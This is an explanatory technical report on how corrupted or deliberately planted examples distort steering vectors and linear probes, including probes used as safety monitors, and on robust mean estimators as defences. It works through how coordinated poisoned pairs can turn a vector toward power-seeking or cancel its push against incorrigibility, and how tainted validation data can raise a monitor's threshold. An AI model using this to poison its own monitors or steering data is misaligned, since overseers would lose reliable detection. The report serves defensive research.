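# Poisoned and anomalous examples in the datasets behind steering vectors and linear probes

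## How example pairs become steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait of its output, such as formality or flattery. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the same internal state into a score for whether a trait is present. Both depend on a direction in the model's internal space, which developers usually compute from examples that show the trait and examples that don't. Bad examples can spoil that direction, whether they got in by accident (a wrong label, a failed generation) or somebody planted them. How many bad examples it takes is partly an old statistical question and partly a new empirical question about language models.

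AI companies already use these directions for safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes running in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of review by another model. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during testing before its 2025 release, partly with directions from example pairs, to reduce how often its output mentioned being in a test. A spoiled direction could lead to missed attacks or a misleading test result.

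### From a pair of texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation has d dimensions, often several thousand. Steering and linear probing both rely on the hypothesis that many traits correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation further along a direction means more of the trait.

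*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding such directions, and much later work follows it. One of the paper's example questions concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. The developers want the model to use more slang and less formal language, and they ask whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. To make a contrastive pair, a researcher makes two copies of the question and adds "A" to the end of one and "B" to the end of the other. The copy ending in "A" is the positive text because it shows the trait, and the other is the negative text. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Layer 13 worked best for the smaller of the paper's two Llama 2 models.

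The next step is to subtract one text's activation from the other's. The two texts are identical up to the final letter, so general information about slang or formality mostly cancels. The result combines the difference between consenting and refusing, the difference between the letters A and B, and anything peculiar to this question. A single pair isn't enough to separate these. Some early work still used single pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) built a vector from "Love" minus "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged over hundreds of pairs. If the consenting answer is A in about half of the questions and B in the rest, the difference between the letters cancels in the average, and so do most effects of each question's topic and wording.

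Write aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the activations of the positive and negative text in pair i, out of n pairs. The vector is

v = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = (mean of the positives) − (mean of the negatives).

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a good argument for using the difference of means. It proves that, of all fixed vectors one could add to the negative activations, this one brings them closest on average to their positive partners, measured by squared distance. This follows because the mean is the best constant guess for a set of vectors under squared error. But squaring also means that a pair twice as far off counts four times as much, so the optimal vector shifts toward extreme pairs. Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean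 value.

### Steering and monitoring

To steer, a developer picks a steering strength α and replaces the activation a at the chosen layer with

a′ = a + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. On held-out multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, Panickssery and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2 model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Steering also affected free text. In response to the opinion that people should eat only dessert, the smaller model produced enthusiastic agreement with a sycophancy vector added and a polite objection with it subtracted. Large values of α degrade the text, so only a limited range is usable.

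The same vector can also be used for detection. The dot product v · a is large when the activation points along the trait's direction, so it can serve as a score. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations at each token of a reply about hacking a friend's Instagram account. The similarity was positive at phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative at the words describing the hack. A developer then sets a threshold τ and flags everything that scores above it, and a probe that does this on live traffic is called a monitor.

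Probes more often get their direction from logistic regression. Here the probe estimates the probability that an activation a shows the trait as

p = σ(w · a + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, w is the direction and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. At each step of plain gradient descent, w moves in proportion to Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. If training starts with w and b at zero, every pᵢ is one half, and with equal numbers of positives and negatives the first step points exactly along the difference of means. So the two methods are close relatives. They part ways after that. Examples that the probe already classifies with confidence have yᵢ − pᵢ near zero and hardly count any more, while examples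 on the wrong side keep nearly their full weight. An example with the wrong label is on the wrong side for any good probe, so it goes on pulling.

The simpler method, the difference of means, seems to work better for steering. Im and Li compared it with a classifier's direction and two other alternatives on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, and it did best on all seven in the multiple-choice tests. For monitoring, practitioners have moved beyond the plain linear probe. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, while the more elaborate probe they selected missed 3%. Results on corrupted linear probes therefore may not fully apply to deployed monitors.

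### Where the examples come from

Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a set that people at Anthropic had written by hand, and had GPT-4 write the questions on hallucination and refusal. Later projects rely more on models to write the examples. For *Persona Matters* (2026), the researchers wrote two system prompts (standing instructions) for each trait, one telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite. They asked the model the same 20 questions under both prompts and used its answers as the examples.

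A model does not always follow such instructions, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a second model to rate every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative answer scored below 50. This filter removes failed examples, but not pairs whose answers differ in another trait as well as the intended one.

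Training data for probes tends to come from more varied sources. Kramár and colleagues combined attack prompts labelled by security experts, synthetic conversations, and, as harmless examples, user traffic with personal details removed. They suspect that some of their data is mislabelled.

The datasets behind steering vectors can be very small. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) used 20 pairs per trait. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer et al., 2026) used 1,000 pairs per behaviour, 800 to compute the vector and 200 to test it. One pair therefore contributes 5% of the average in the smaller dataset and 0.125% in the larger. Even 800 pairs are few compared with the number of dimensions, for which Anderson et al. give 4,096 as an example, and this shortage of data matters a good deal for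 statistical defences.

Many users don't compute their own steering vectors. llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, can load a ready-made steering vector (called a "control vector" there) from a file. Its Debian manual lists options for loading several such files, scaling each one and choosing the layers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found vectors for popular open models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also found software libraries, such as repeng, that handle every step from dataset to steered model. The open-source toolkit presented in *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) comes with precomputed vectors for eight areas of use, one of which is safety, including control over refusals. People share datasets the same way. Anderson and colleagues downloaded theirs, including an expanded version with 8,268 examples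 from a Hugging Face user.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues acknowledge that sharing steering vectors is still much less common than sharing whole models. A vector file holds only numbers, so anyone who downloads one without its dataset has to trust examples they can't inspect. If the dataset is available, a user can read the texts and recompute the vector to check that it matches them, but a match doesn't show that the texts are sound.

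### Four kinds of corruption

An inlier is an example that represents the intended trait, and an outlier is one that does not. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the n examples that are corrupted. The damage can vary widely at the same ε, depending on what the corrupted examples have in common.

In the simplest case, text unrelated to the trait is added to the dataset or replaces existing examples, perhaps because an automatic generator failed. Anderson and colleagues imitate this by replacing pairs with sentences of random characters. These outliers share no theme, so their differences point in no common direction.

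In a pair with swapped labels, the texts are fine but each has the other's label. In the slang example, the refusal to change would be labeled as the corrigible answer. A swapped pair contributes exactly the opposite of what it should. Annotators also make this mistake by accident.

Coordinated corruption means replacing some of a dataset's pairs with pairs that all represent one other behaviour. For example, someone might replace some of the pairs in a dataset about cooperation between AI systems with pairs about seeking power. Each planted pair can be a well-formed example of power-seeking, and because the planted pairs all represent the same behaviour, their effects add up.

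Small edits to many texts can contaminate a dataset without making any pair look like an outlier. Aidakhmetov and colleagues changed a few words per text, mostly to near-synonyms, and left each example recognisably about its declared trait. The contamination fraction is not much use here, because it may be close to 100% of texts but only a few percent of words. Methods that search for a minority of strange examples therefore have no obvious group to find.

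### Angle, length and threshold

A corrupted steering vector can differ from the clean one in direction or length. Anderson and colleagues measure the difference in direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measure the difference in length with the projected norm, which is the length of the corrupted vector's projection onto the clean one.

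The distinction is useful because the two kinds of corruption affect the vector differently. If the labels of a randomly chosen fraction ε of the pairs are swapped, each swapped pair subtracts what it used to add, and the clean vector v becomes, on average, (1 − 2ε)v. With ε = 0.2, it keeps its direction and loses 40% of its length. If coordinated corruption instead replaces the same fifth of the pairs with pairs for another behaviour, whose vector is u, the vector becomes (1 − ε)v + εu, or 0.8v + 0.2u. When u is as long as v and at right angles to it, the projected norm falls by only 20%, but the vector turns by about 14 degrees and gains a component that strengthens the other behaviour.

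If corruption shortens a steering vector, the user can in principle easily fix it by raising α until the effect returns, though somebody who relies on the strength recommended with a downloaded vector may never do so. An error in the vector's direction is worse, because raising α amplifies the unwanted component along with the wanted one. A vector can also be too short without any corruption. Im and Li construct a case in which a classifier finds nearly the right direction, but the steering vector taken from it is much too short.

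For a probe, length alone matters less, because multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change how the texts are ranked, and a new threshold restores the old decisions. But bad examples can also affect the threshold. In the training data, they can shift the offset b, which has the same effect as moving τ. Developers also often choose τ on a separate validation set, which may contain bad examples too. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on such a set, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Suppose 1% of the supposedly ordinary traffic in that set were real attack requests, and the probe correctly gave them high scores. Flagging them would raise the measured false alarm rate by one percentage point, which adds as much to the weighted sum as missing a tenth of the known attacks. Minimising the sum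 could then lead to a higher threshold that lets more attacks through, even if the direction were flawless and the training data clean.

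## How few examples can redirect a difference of means

In theory, a single bad example can ruin a difference of means, however large the dataset. Suppose someone replaces one of the n positive activations with one a distance t away. The mean of the positives, and therefore the steering vector, moves by t/n. Since t can be arbitrarily large in the formula, so can the error. In practice, the activations come from a language model reading text, so t is bounded. The number of bad examples needed depends on how far each replacement is from the original activation, relative to the length of the clean steering vector, and on whether the replacements shift the mean in the same direction.

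### The breakdown point

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalled that he had worked out approximations for how an estimate responds to a little contamination and needed some indication of how much contamination these approximations could handle. The breakdown point is the amount of contamination at which the error can become infinite. His rule of thumb was that the approximations are very accurate up to about a quarter of that amount. He didn't mean the breakdown point as the amount of bad data that an estimate can safely take.

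Hampel's definition applies to infinitely large samples. The widely used version for finite samples comes from David Donoho in 1982 and from Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. In the notation of this report's other formulas, the definition that Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give is

ε* = (1/n) · min{k : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞}.

Here X is the original sample of n points and T is the estimate. X′ is any sample that keeps at least n − k of the original points and replaces the rest with anything, and "sup" is the largest error over all such samples (strictly, the least upper bound). For the mean, k = 1 is enough to make this error unbounded, so the breakdown point is 1/n. This gets smaller as the dataset grows, even though each example then counts for less, because the definition doesn't limit how far away the bad example can be. In a dataset ten times as large, the bad example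 has to move ten times as far to shift the mean by the same amount.

The median is much less sensitive to bad values than the mean. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and a median of 4. If a typing error turns the 2 into 1,000, the mean jumps to 203.6, but the median only moves to 5. If the 3 also becomes 1,000, the median is 6, which is still one of the original numbers. A third such error brings the median to 1,000. In general, the breakdown point of the median is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is about one half.

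The median is commonly extended to vectors in two ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately, so its breakdown point is still about one half. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. Each example pulls on it equally hard at any distance, whereas the pull on a mean grows with distance. A minority of examples therefore can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far, and its breakdown point is also about one half.

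Davies and Gather prove that no estimate can do better if it must shift with the dataset. Suppose someone moves half of the points by a huge distance t and leaves the other half in place. From the data alone, no one can distinguish this from the case where the second half was left in place and the first half was moved by −t. An estimate must give the same answer in both cases, so it is far off in at least one of them.

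A more obvious remedy is to throw out the strange-looking points and average the rest. Donoho and Gasko (1992) report in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* that various methods of this kind have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is less than one example in a dataset of 800.

### Finite errors can still be large

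If an estimator has a breakdown point of one half, its error stays finite as long as clean examples are in the majority, but the error can still be large enough to make the estimate useless.

In *Robust Estimation* (1973), Hampel collected error rates from medical, industrial and seismological data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were usual. Suppose that 10% of the values are wrong and all lie far to the left, while the correct values follow a normal distribution. Half of all the data must lie on each side of the median, so the median moves left until only 44.4% of the correct values are below it, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. With 40% wrong values, the shift is 0.97 standard deviations, and the median still hasn't broken down.

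How much a shift of 0.14 standard deviations matters for a steering vector depends on the gap between positives and negatives. Suppose that in some coordinate the positives lie only 0.1 standard deviations to the right of the negatives. If 10% of the positives are bad in the way just described, the difference between the medians goes from 0.1 to −0.04. The coordinate now has the wrong sign, even though the contamination is only a fifth of the median's 50% breakdown point. The same can happen in many coordinates at once, which is one reason errors tend to grow with the number of dimensions.

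We can bound the error of the geometric median. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model across many machines when some may send false results, but their definition of robustness is useful here because it bounds the remaining error. They call a rule for combining vectors robust if its error is at most κ times the average distance of the honest vectors from their own mean, wherever the bad vectors are.

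The value of κ for the geometric median follows from the triangle inequality. Let m be the mean of the honest examples, s their average distance from m, and D the distance from m to the geometric median. Going from m to the geometric median brings each bad example closer by at most D. It puts each honest example further away by at least D minus twice that example's distance from m. Because the geometric median has the smallest total distance, the gains must be at least as large as the losses:

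εD ≥ (1 − ε)(D − 2s), and so D ≤ s · 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the error is at most 2.25s, and at ε = 0.4 it is at most 6s. The bound becomes infinite at ε = 0.5, which is the breakdown point. For some data, 2.25s is much larger than the steering vector, because texts about different topics can have activations that lie far from their mean. If s is 40 and the vector has length 4, the bound at ε = 0.1 allows an error of 90. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound alone doesn't rule out a vector that points in the opposite direction.

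### A criterion for directions

The usual definition also has a more basic problem with directions. Two directions are never more than 180 degrees apart, so the error can't become infinite, and a direction never breaks down under the formula above.

Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, simulated two classes of 100 points in a plane, with the positives around (1, 0) and the negatives around (−1, 0), and replaced one positive point with an outlier near (−240, 0). Logistic regression then misclassified 45% of points, close to chance, and its direction turned by more than 90 degrees. Its coefficients remained finite, however, so it had not broken down under the old definition.

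They therefore define an angular breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad examples that can turn the direction by 90 degrees or more. They prove that it is 1/n for logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines, another common kind of linear classifier. The difference of means fails in the same example. The clean vector has a length of 2, and the outlier has moved 241 units against it. A hundredth of that is 2.41, enough to reverse the vector. Zhao and colleagues also tried an outlier near (−180, 0), which would have subtracted only 1.81 and left a very short vector that still pointed the right way.

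Statisticians who work with directional data, such as wind directions, have usually defined breakdown as a full reversal of 180 degrees. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, prefer to define it as the point where the direction becomes undefined, which happens when the examples cancel and leave a vector of length zero. By their criterion the breakdown point is at most one half, and it can be much lower if the clean examples point in many different directions. He and Simpson (1992), in *Robust Direction Estimation*, had likewise found that breakdown points near one half are possible only for concentrated data.

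Scaling the difference within each contrastive pair to length 1 before averaging prevents any pair from counting more than another, but this defence offers little protection when the trait is only weakly present in the clean data. The clean average then has a length r, which is 1 if all the pairs point the same way and close to 0 if they mostly disagree. Replacing a random fraction ε of the pairs with ones that point exactly against the clean average leaves (1 − ε)r − ε, which reaches zero at ε = r/(1 + r). That is half of the dataset if the clean pairs agree perfectly, but only one pair in eleven if r is 0.1.

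For steering, 90 degrees is a lenient limit, because a vector that has turned by 45 degrees already contains as much of the unwanted direction as of the wanted one. It makes more sense to choose a tolerable angle and then calculate how many examples it takes to exceed it.

### Moving some of the positives

Suppose that someone moves a fraction ε of the positive activations by a distance R, all in the direction of a unit vector u, and leaves the negatives alone. The mean of the positives moves by εR in that direction, so the steering vector becomes

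v′ = v + εRu.

If u is at right angles to v, the two parts form the sides of a right-angled triangle, and the vector turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = εR/‖v‖.

With n = 100 positive examples, a clean vector v of length 4, and R = 40, moving one example adds 0.4 at right angles to v and turns the vector by 5.7 degrees. Moving ten adds 4 and turns it by 45 degrees. Its component along v is still 4, so a developer who only checks whether the vector still strengthens the intended trait might notice nothing wrong.

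If the ten examples move directly against v instead, they cancel it exactly. With eleven, the vector points backwards and has a length of 0.4. When εR is less than ‖v‖, the examples turn the vector most by moving slightly against v rather than at right angles to it. The largest angle of turn, θ, satisfies sin θ = εR/‖v‖. For five examples this gives 30 degrees, compared with 27 degrees at right angles.

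The result depends on R only through the ratio R/‖v‖, so the same bad examples turn the short vector of a weak trait more than the long vector of a strong one. One example moved by 40 would turn the vector by 27 degrees in a dataset with 20 positives, the number Aidakhmetov and colleagues used per trait, but by only 0.7 degrees with the 800 that Anderson and colleagues used. If an attacker can also alter the negatives, moving them in the opposite direction doubles the effect, so five bad pairs turn the vector as far as ten bad positives.

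This assumes that the bad examples all move in the same direction. If ten examples each move by 40 in unrelated directions, most of their effects cancel. The combined displacement grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 40 · √10/100, or 1.3, instead of 4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles to v and to each other, so the vector turns by about 18 degrees rather than 45. Accidental errors with no common cause should therefore do less harm than the same number of planted examples. Accidental errors with a common cause, such as a faulty template that affects every tenth text, would count as coordinated.

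A developer could also look for the bad examples and remove them. Hampel (1973) suggested that statisticians had got by with the mean for so long because people threw away obvious outliers before averaging. He also warned that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at. His warning applies to datasets that one language model writes and another filters.

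A group of outliers can be hard to detect. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, point out that a single point can move the mean arbitrarily far, but is then easy to find because it lies further out than everything else. A tight cluster at the same distance from the mean as the clean points is harder to deal with. In the example above, suppose that the clean positives also lie about 40 from their mean, each in its own direction, mostly because the questions cover different topics. Ten planted positives at a distance of 40, all in one direction, are then no further out than the others. Comparing each positive with its own negative could still expose them, since in a clean pair the topic largely cancels and leaves a much shorter difference. That check fails if the planted texts come as complete pairs with differences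 of ordinary length.

### Replacing whole pairs

Complete pairs are also what a contributor to a dataset would normally supply. The earlier formula for coordinated corruption holds for any replacement of a random fraction ε of the pairs:

v′ = (1 − ε)v + εw,

where w is the difference of means that the replacements would give by themselves. The effect of any kind of replacement depends only on w.

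For random text, w is close to zero, and the vector shrinks to 1 − ε of its length without turning much. For swapped labels, w equals −v, so the vector is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. It becomes zero when half of the labels are wrong and reverses when more than half are.

Pairs that represent another behaviour fall somewhere in between, depending on how that behaviour relates to the intended one. Anderson and colleagues found that the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for incorrigibility (resisting correction by humans) had a cosine similarity of −0.67, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions. If w is as long as v and their cosine similarity is c, the component of v′ along v is (1 − ε) + εc and the component at right angles to v is ε√(1 − c²), both as fractions of ‖v‖. With c = −0.67 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.67 and 0.15, and the vector turns by about 13 degrees. With ε =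 0.4, they are 0.33 and 0.30, and it turns by about 42 degrees.

The table applies the same formula to other replacements. The cosine of 0.80 is the one Anderson and colleagues found between coordination with other AI systems and power-seeking. The projected norm is again given as a share of the clean length.

| Replacement pairs | Projected norm, ε = 0.2 | Turn, ε = 0.2 | Projected norm, ε = 0.4 | Turn, ε = 0.4 |
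|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text (w = 0) | 0.80 | 0° | 0.60 | 0° |
| Swapped labels (w = −v) | 0.60 | 0° | 0.20 | 0° |
| Other behaviour, cosine −0.67 | 0.67 | 13° | 0.33 | 42° |
| Other behaviour, cosine 0 | 0.80 | 14° | 0.60 | 34° |
| Other behaviour, cosine 0.80 | 0.96 | 7° | 0.92 | 15° |

At 20% contamination, an opposed behaviour mostly shortens the vector and turns it no more than an unrelated behaviour does. The angle more than triples between 20% and 40% because the part perpendicular to the clean vector starts to dominate once little of the clean vector is left. A closely related behaviour hardly changes the vector's angle or length, so it would be the hardest to notice by comparing the corrupted vector with a clean one.

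The angle also doesn't fully describe what happens to the second behaviour. The clean vector for coordination has a component of −0.67 along the direction for incorrigibility, so adding it should make a model less incorrigible. With 20% of the pairs replaced, the component is −0.34, and with 40% it is almost exactly zero. Up to that point, the planted pairs only weaken and then remove the vector's push against incorrigibility, which a user may have been relying on without knowing.

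These fractions are much larger than in the example with moved positives, where 11% was enough for a reversal. The formula can be written as v′ = v + ε(w − v), so replacing pairs moves the vector by ε times the length of w − v, and this length corresponds to R. If w is as long as v, the length of w − v is at most 2‖v‖, which it reaches when the labels are swapped. In the earlier example R was 10‖v‖, five times as much, so a fifth of the contamination was enough to cancel the vector. To use fewer pairs, an attacker needs ones with a larger difference between positive and negative. For example, if w is at right angles to v, replacing 20% of the pairs turns the vector by 14 degrees when w is as long as v, and by 27 degrees when w is twice as long.

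### What text allows

How large R can be depends on the language model rather than on statistics, because a contributor supplies text and the model turns it into activations. Someone with a copy of the model can compute the activation of any text and search for texts whose activations lie far out in a useful direction, but they can't reach an activation that no text produces. If the texts must also pass as examples of the declared trait, the choice is even narrower.

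Anderson and colleagues corrupted activations in some experiments and texts in others. They first placed a cluster of outliers directly among the activations. It made up 30% of the data and lay far enough away to turn the vector by whatever angle they wanted. If only the positives move, and at right angles to v, the formula above gives a distance of 3.3 times ‖v‖ for a 45-degree turn. In their main experiments they corrupted the texts instead, so they could not choose the angle. They also gave the steered models a short test of general knowledge. Vectors from corrupted text hardly changed the scores, while vectors from corrupted activations made them more variable. Anderson and colleagues think this suggests that corrupted text keeps the model's activations within their normal range and that direct tampering may not. This evidence is indirect, because the test measures the effect of the finished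 vector and not how far each example lies from that range.

If R has no limit, moving one positive example is always enough to cancel v, but with a limit it takes at least n‖v‖/R moved positives, a number that grows in proportion to n. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a family of classifiers with a penalty on large coefficients, the number of outliers needed for a breakdown also grows with the number of examples if the features are bounded. With such limits, adding clean examples protects against a fixed number of bad ones, though not against a fixed percentage.

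The limit may not be tight, because some tokens in ordinary text have activations many times longer than the rest. It also constrains only people who contribute text. Anyone who supplies stored activations can choose R freely, so the breakdown point of 1/n applies in full.

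## What theory promises from robust means in high dimensions

Outliers are hard for any method to detect when they form a tight cluster no further from the mean than the clean examples are. Computer scientists have worked on this case more than any other since 2016. They have developed robust mean estimators, which limit the influence of corrupted examples, and proved that the error grows little or not at all with the number of dimensions. But the proofs assume far more examples than a typical steering dataset contains.

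A developer could use such an estimator to estimate the means of the positives and the negatives separately and then subtract one from the other, or could subtract within each contrastive pair and then estimate the mean of the differences. The mathematics is the same for both, so the rest of the discussion is about estimating a single mean.

### Adding examples and removing them

Peter Huber proposed the most common model of contamination in 1964. Each example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

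X ~ (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Q can be anything, but whoever picks it can't see the clean examples first and can't remove any of them. This fits a stranger who contributes a batch of pairs to a shared dataset, or a text generator that fails one time in ten.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, consider a stronger adversary, who inspects all n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Someone who assembles the final version of a dataset has this power and could, for instance, replace the clearest demonstrations of the trait with other texts.

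Only removing examples does limited damage. If the clean values in some direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, deleting the highest 10% of them from a large dataset lowers the mean by about 0.2, however many dimensions there are. Added points can shift the mean by any amount. Anderson and Phillips also saw no large differences between estimators when they only removed examples, so they concentrated on added ones.

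### Why the outliers look ordinary

In high dimensions, even clean examples lie far from their mean. If the data are scaled so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, a clean example's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √d. With d = 4096, that is about 64, and if the clean examples are normally distributed, about 95% of them are at a distance between 62.6 and 65.4.

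Suppose that 10% of the examples are bad and all sit at one point, one standard deviation above the clean mean in each of the 4,096 coordinates. No single coordinate looks odd, since about 16% of clean values are higher. The point is √4096 = 64 from the clean mean, about as far as a typical clean example. But the bad examples raise the overall mean by 0.1 in every coordinate, which shifts it by a total distance of 0.1 · 64 = 6.4. In general, a fraction ε of bad examples placed this way in d dimensions shifts the mean by ε√d.

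The coordinate-wise median does even worse here. It moves by 0.14 in each coordinate, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, for a total shift of 8.9. The median ignores how far away a value lies, which limits the damage from extreme values, but the values here are mild and shift it as much as extreme ones would.

The geometric median has a similar problem. The clean examples lie in all directions, so their equally strong pulls nearly cancel, while the outliers all pull the same way. Once the estimate has moved a distance t towards the outliers, a clean example pulls it back with only a fraction t/√(t² + d) of its strength, because most of its pull goes sideways. The two sides balance when

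(1 − ε) · t/√(t² + d) = ε,

which gives t = 7.2 in the example. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use a balance of this kind to prove that the error can grow in proportion to ε√d. An error of 7.2 is far below the 144 that the earlier bound of 2.25s would allow for s = 64, but it is still larger than the error of the plain mean.

University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) explains that discarding the most distant examples fails because the cutoff has to be at least about √d to keep most of the clean data, and outliers can sit just inside it. In practice, discarding can even increase the bias, because nobody knows the clean mean and people measure distances from the corrupted one. Here, the corrupted mean has moved towards the cluster of bad examples, so they are 57.6 from it and the clean examples are about 64.3 from it. The most distant 10% are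 therefore all clean, and deleting them raises the bias from 6.4 to 7.1.

An older method, the Tukey median, does work in theory. In 1975, John Tukey proposed measuring the depth of a point as the smallest share of examples on one side of any flat boundary through it. The Tukey median is the deepest point. According to the Washington lecture, with enough data its error at ε = 0.1 is at most 0.84 in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for all datasets. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator whose running time grows with 2^d, a number with more than 1,200 digits when d = 4096.

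### What has to be true of the clean examples

Unlimited computing power wouldn't bring the error down to zero either. If two normal distributions have means 0.28 apart, an adversary with 10% contamination can choose a Q for each that makes the two mixtures identical. As in the proof about the breakdown point, any estimator must then be off by at least 0.14 in at least one of the two cases, no matter how much data it uses. In one dimension the median achieves exactly this error, which is why it's a natural choice there.

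These figures depend on the clean examples being normally distributed. Without any assumption about them, the error has no limit. Diakonikolas and Kane show this with an artificial family of distributions on a line, in which the mean itself occurs with probability ε and no other value occurs twice. In clean data, the first value to repeat is therefore the mean. But an adversary who may replace a share ε of the examples can replace the repeats, and then the mean cannot be determined from the remaining data.

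The same problem can arise in less contrived data, because rare examples can legitimately matter. If 1% of a dataset's texts showed a trait a hundred times as strongly as the rest, they would account for about half of the mean. An estimator that discards such texts gets the wrong answer on clean data, but one that keeps them is easy to attack. Proofs therefore assume a limit on how extreme the clean examples can be, and the smallest achievable error depends on how strict that limit is. The table ignores constant factors and gives errors in units of the clean standard deviation.

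| Assumption about the clean examples | Order of the smallest error | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.10 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, extremes no more common than in a normal distribution (sub-Gaussian) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 |
| Bounded fourth moments, which allows more extremes | ε^(3/4) | 0.18 |
| Variance of at most 1 in every direction, nothing else | √ε | 0.32 |

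The ignored constants can matter. For the last row, *Beyond Catoni* (Gupta, Hopkins and Price, 2024) shows that the constant is close to 2 in high dimensions when ε is small, so the smallest worst-case error is roughly 0.63 rather than 0.32.

Normal distributions appear in both the first and second rows because the fast algorithms known in 2018 could reduce the error only to ε√log(1/ε) for them when the adversary could also remove examples.

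### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

The fast algorithms only need to remove outliers that push the mean the same way, because outliers scattered in random directions mostly cancel. Outliers that push the same way can be detected because they also raise the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the examples moves the mean by δ in some direction, their average distance along that direction is δ/ε, so they contribute at least ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example that is 6.4²/0.1, or about 410, where clean data would have a variance of 1. Measured around the corrupted mean, which is the only one available, the total is about 370. The variance along that direction therefore reveals a cluster that can't be seen by checking one example or one coordinate at a time.

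A standard calculation finds that direction. The covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the examples vary most, and the top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The filter in Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, works like this:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current examples.
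2. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold slightly above 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project every example onto the eigenvector, which turns each one into a single number. Look for a cutoff beyond which there are many more examples than clean data would produce.
5. Delete the examples beyond the cutoff and start again.

In a normal distribution, only 0.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 10% of the projected examples do, nearly all of those must be outliers, and deleting them removes few clean examples. The filter loses some clean examples, but the proof shows that it loses more corrupted ones. It stops when no direction has much more variance than it should, and Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the mean of the remaining examples must then be close to the true mean.

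If the clean examples are sub-Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε) when n is at least of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. If they only have bounded variance, the error is of order √ε, and n only needs to be about d/ε.

The earlier algorithm needed a good deal of tuning to work in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that when they implemented it directly, it often removed no outliers because its cutoffs were so conservative. They now adjust the cutoff until it removes between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of bad examples, ε, which the user has to guess.

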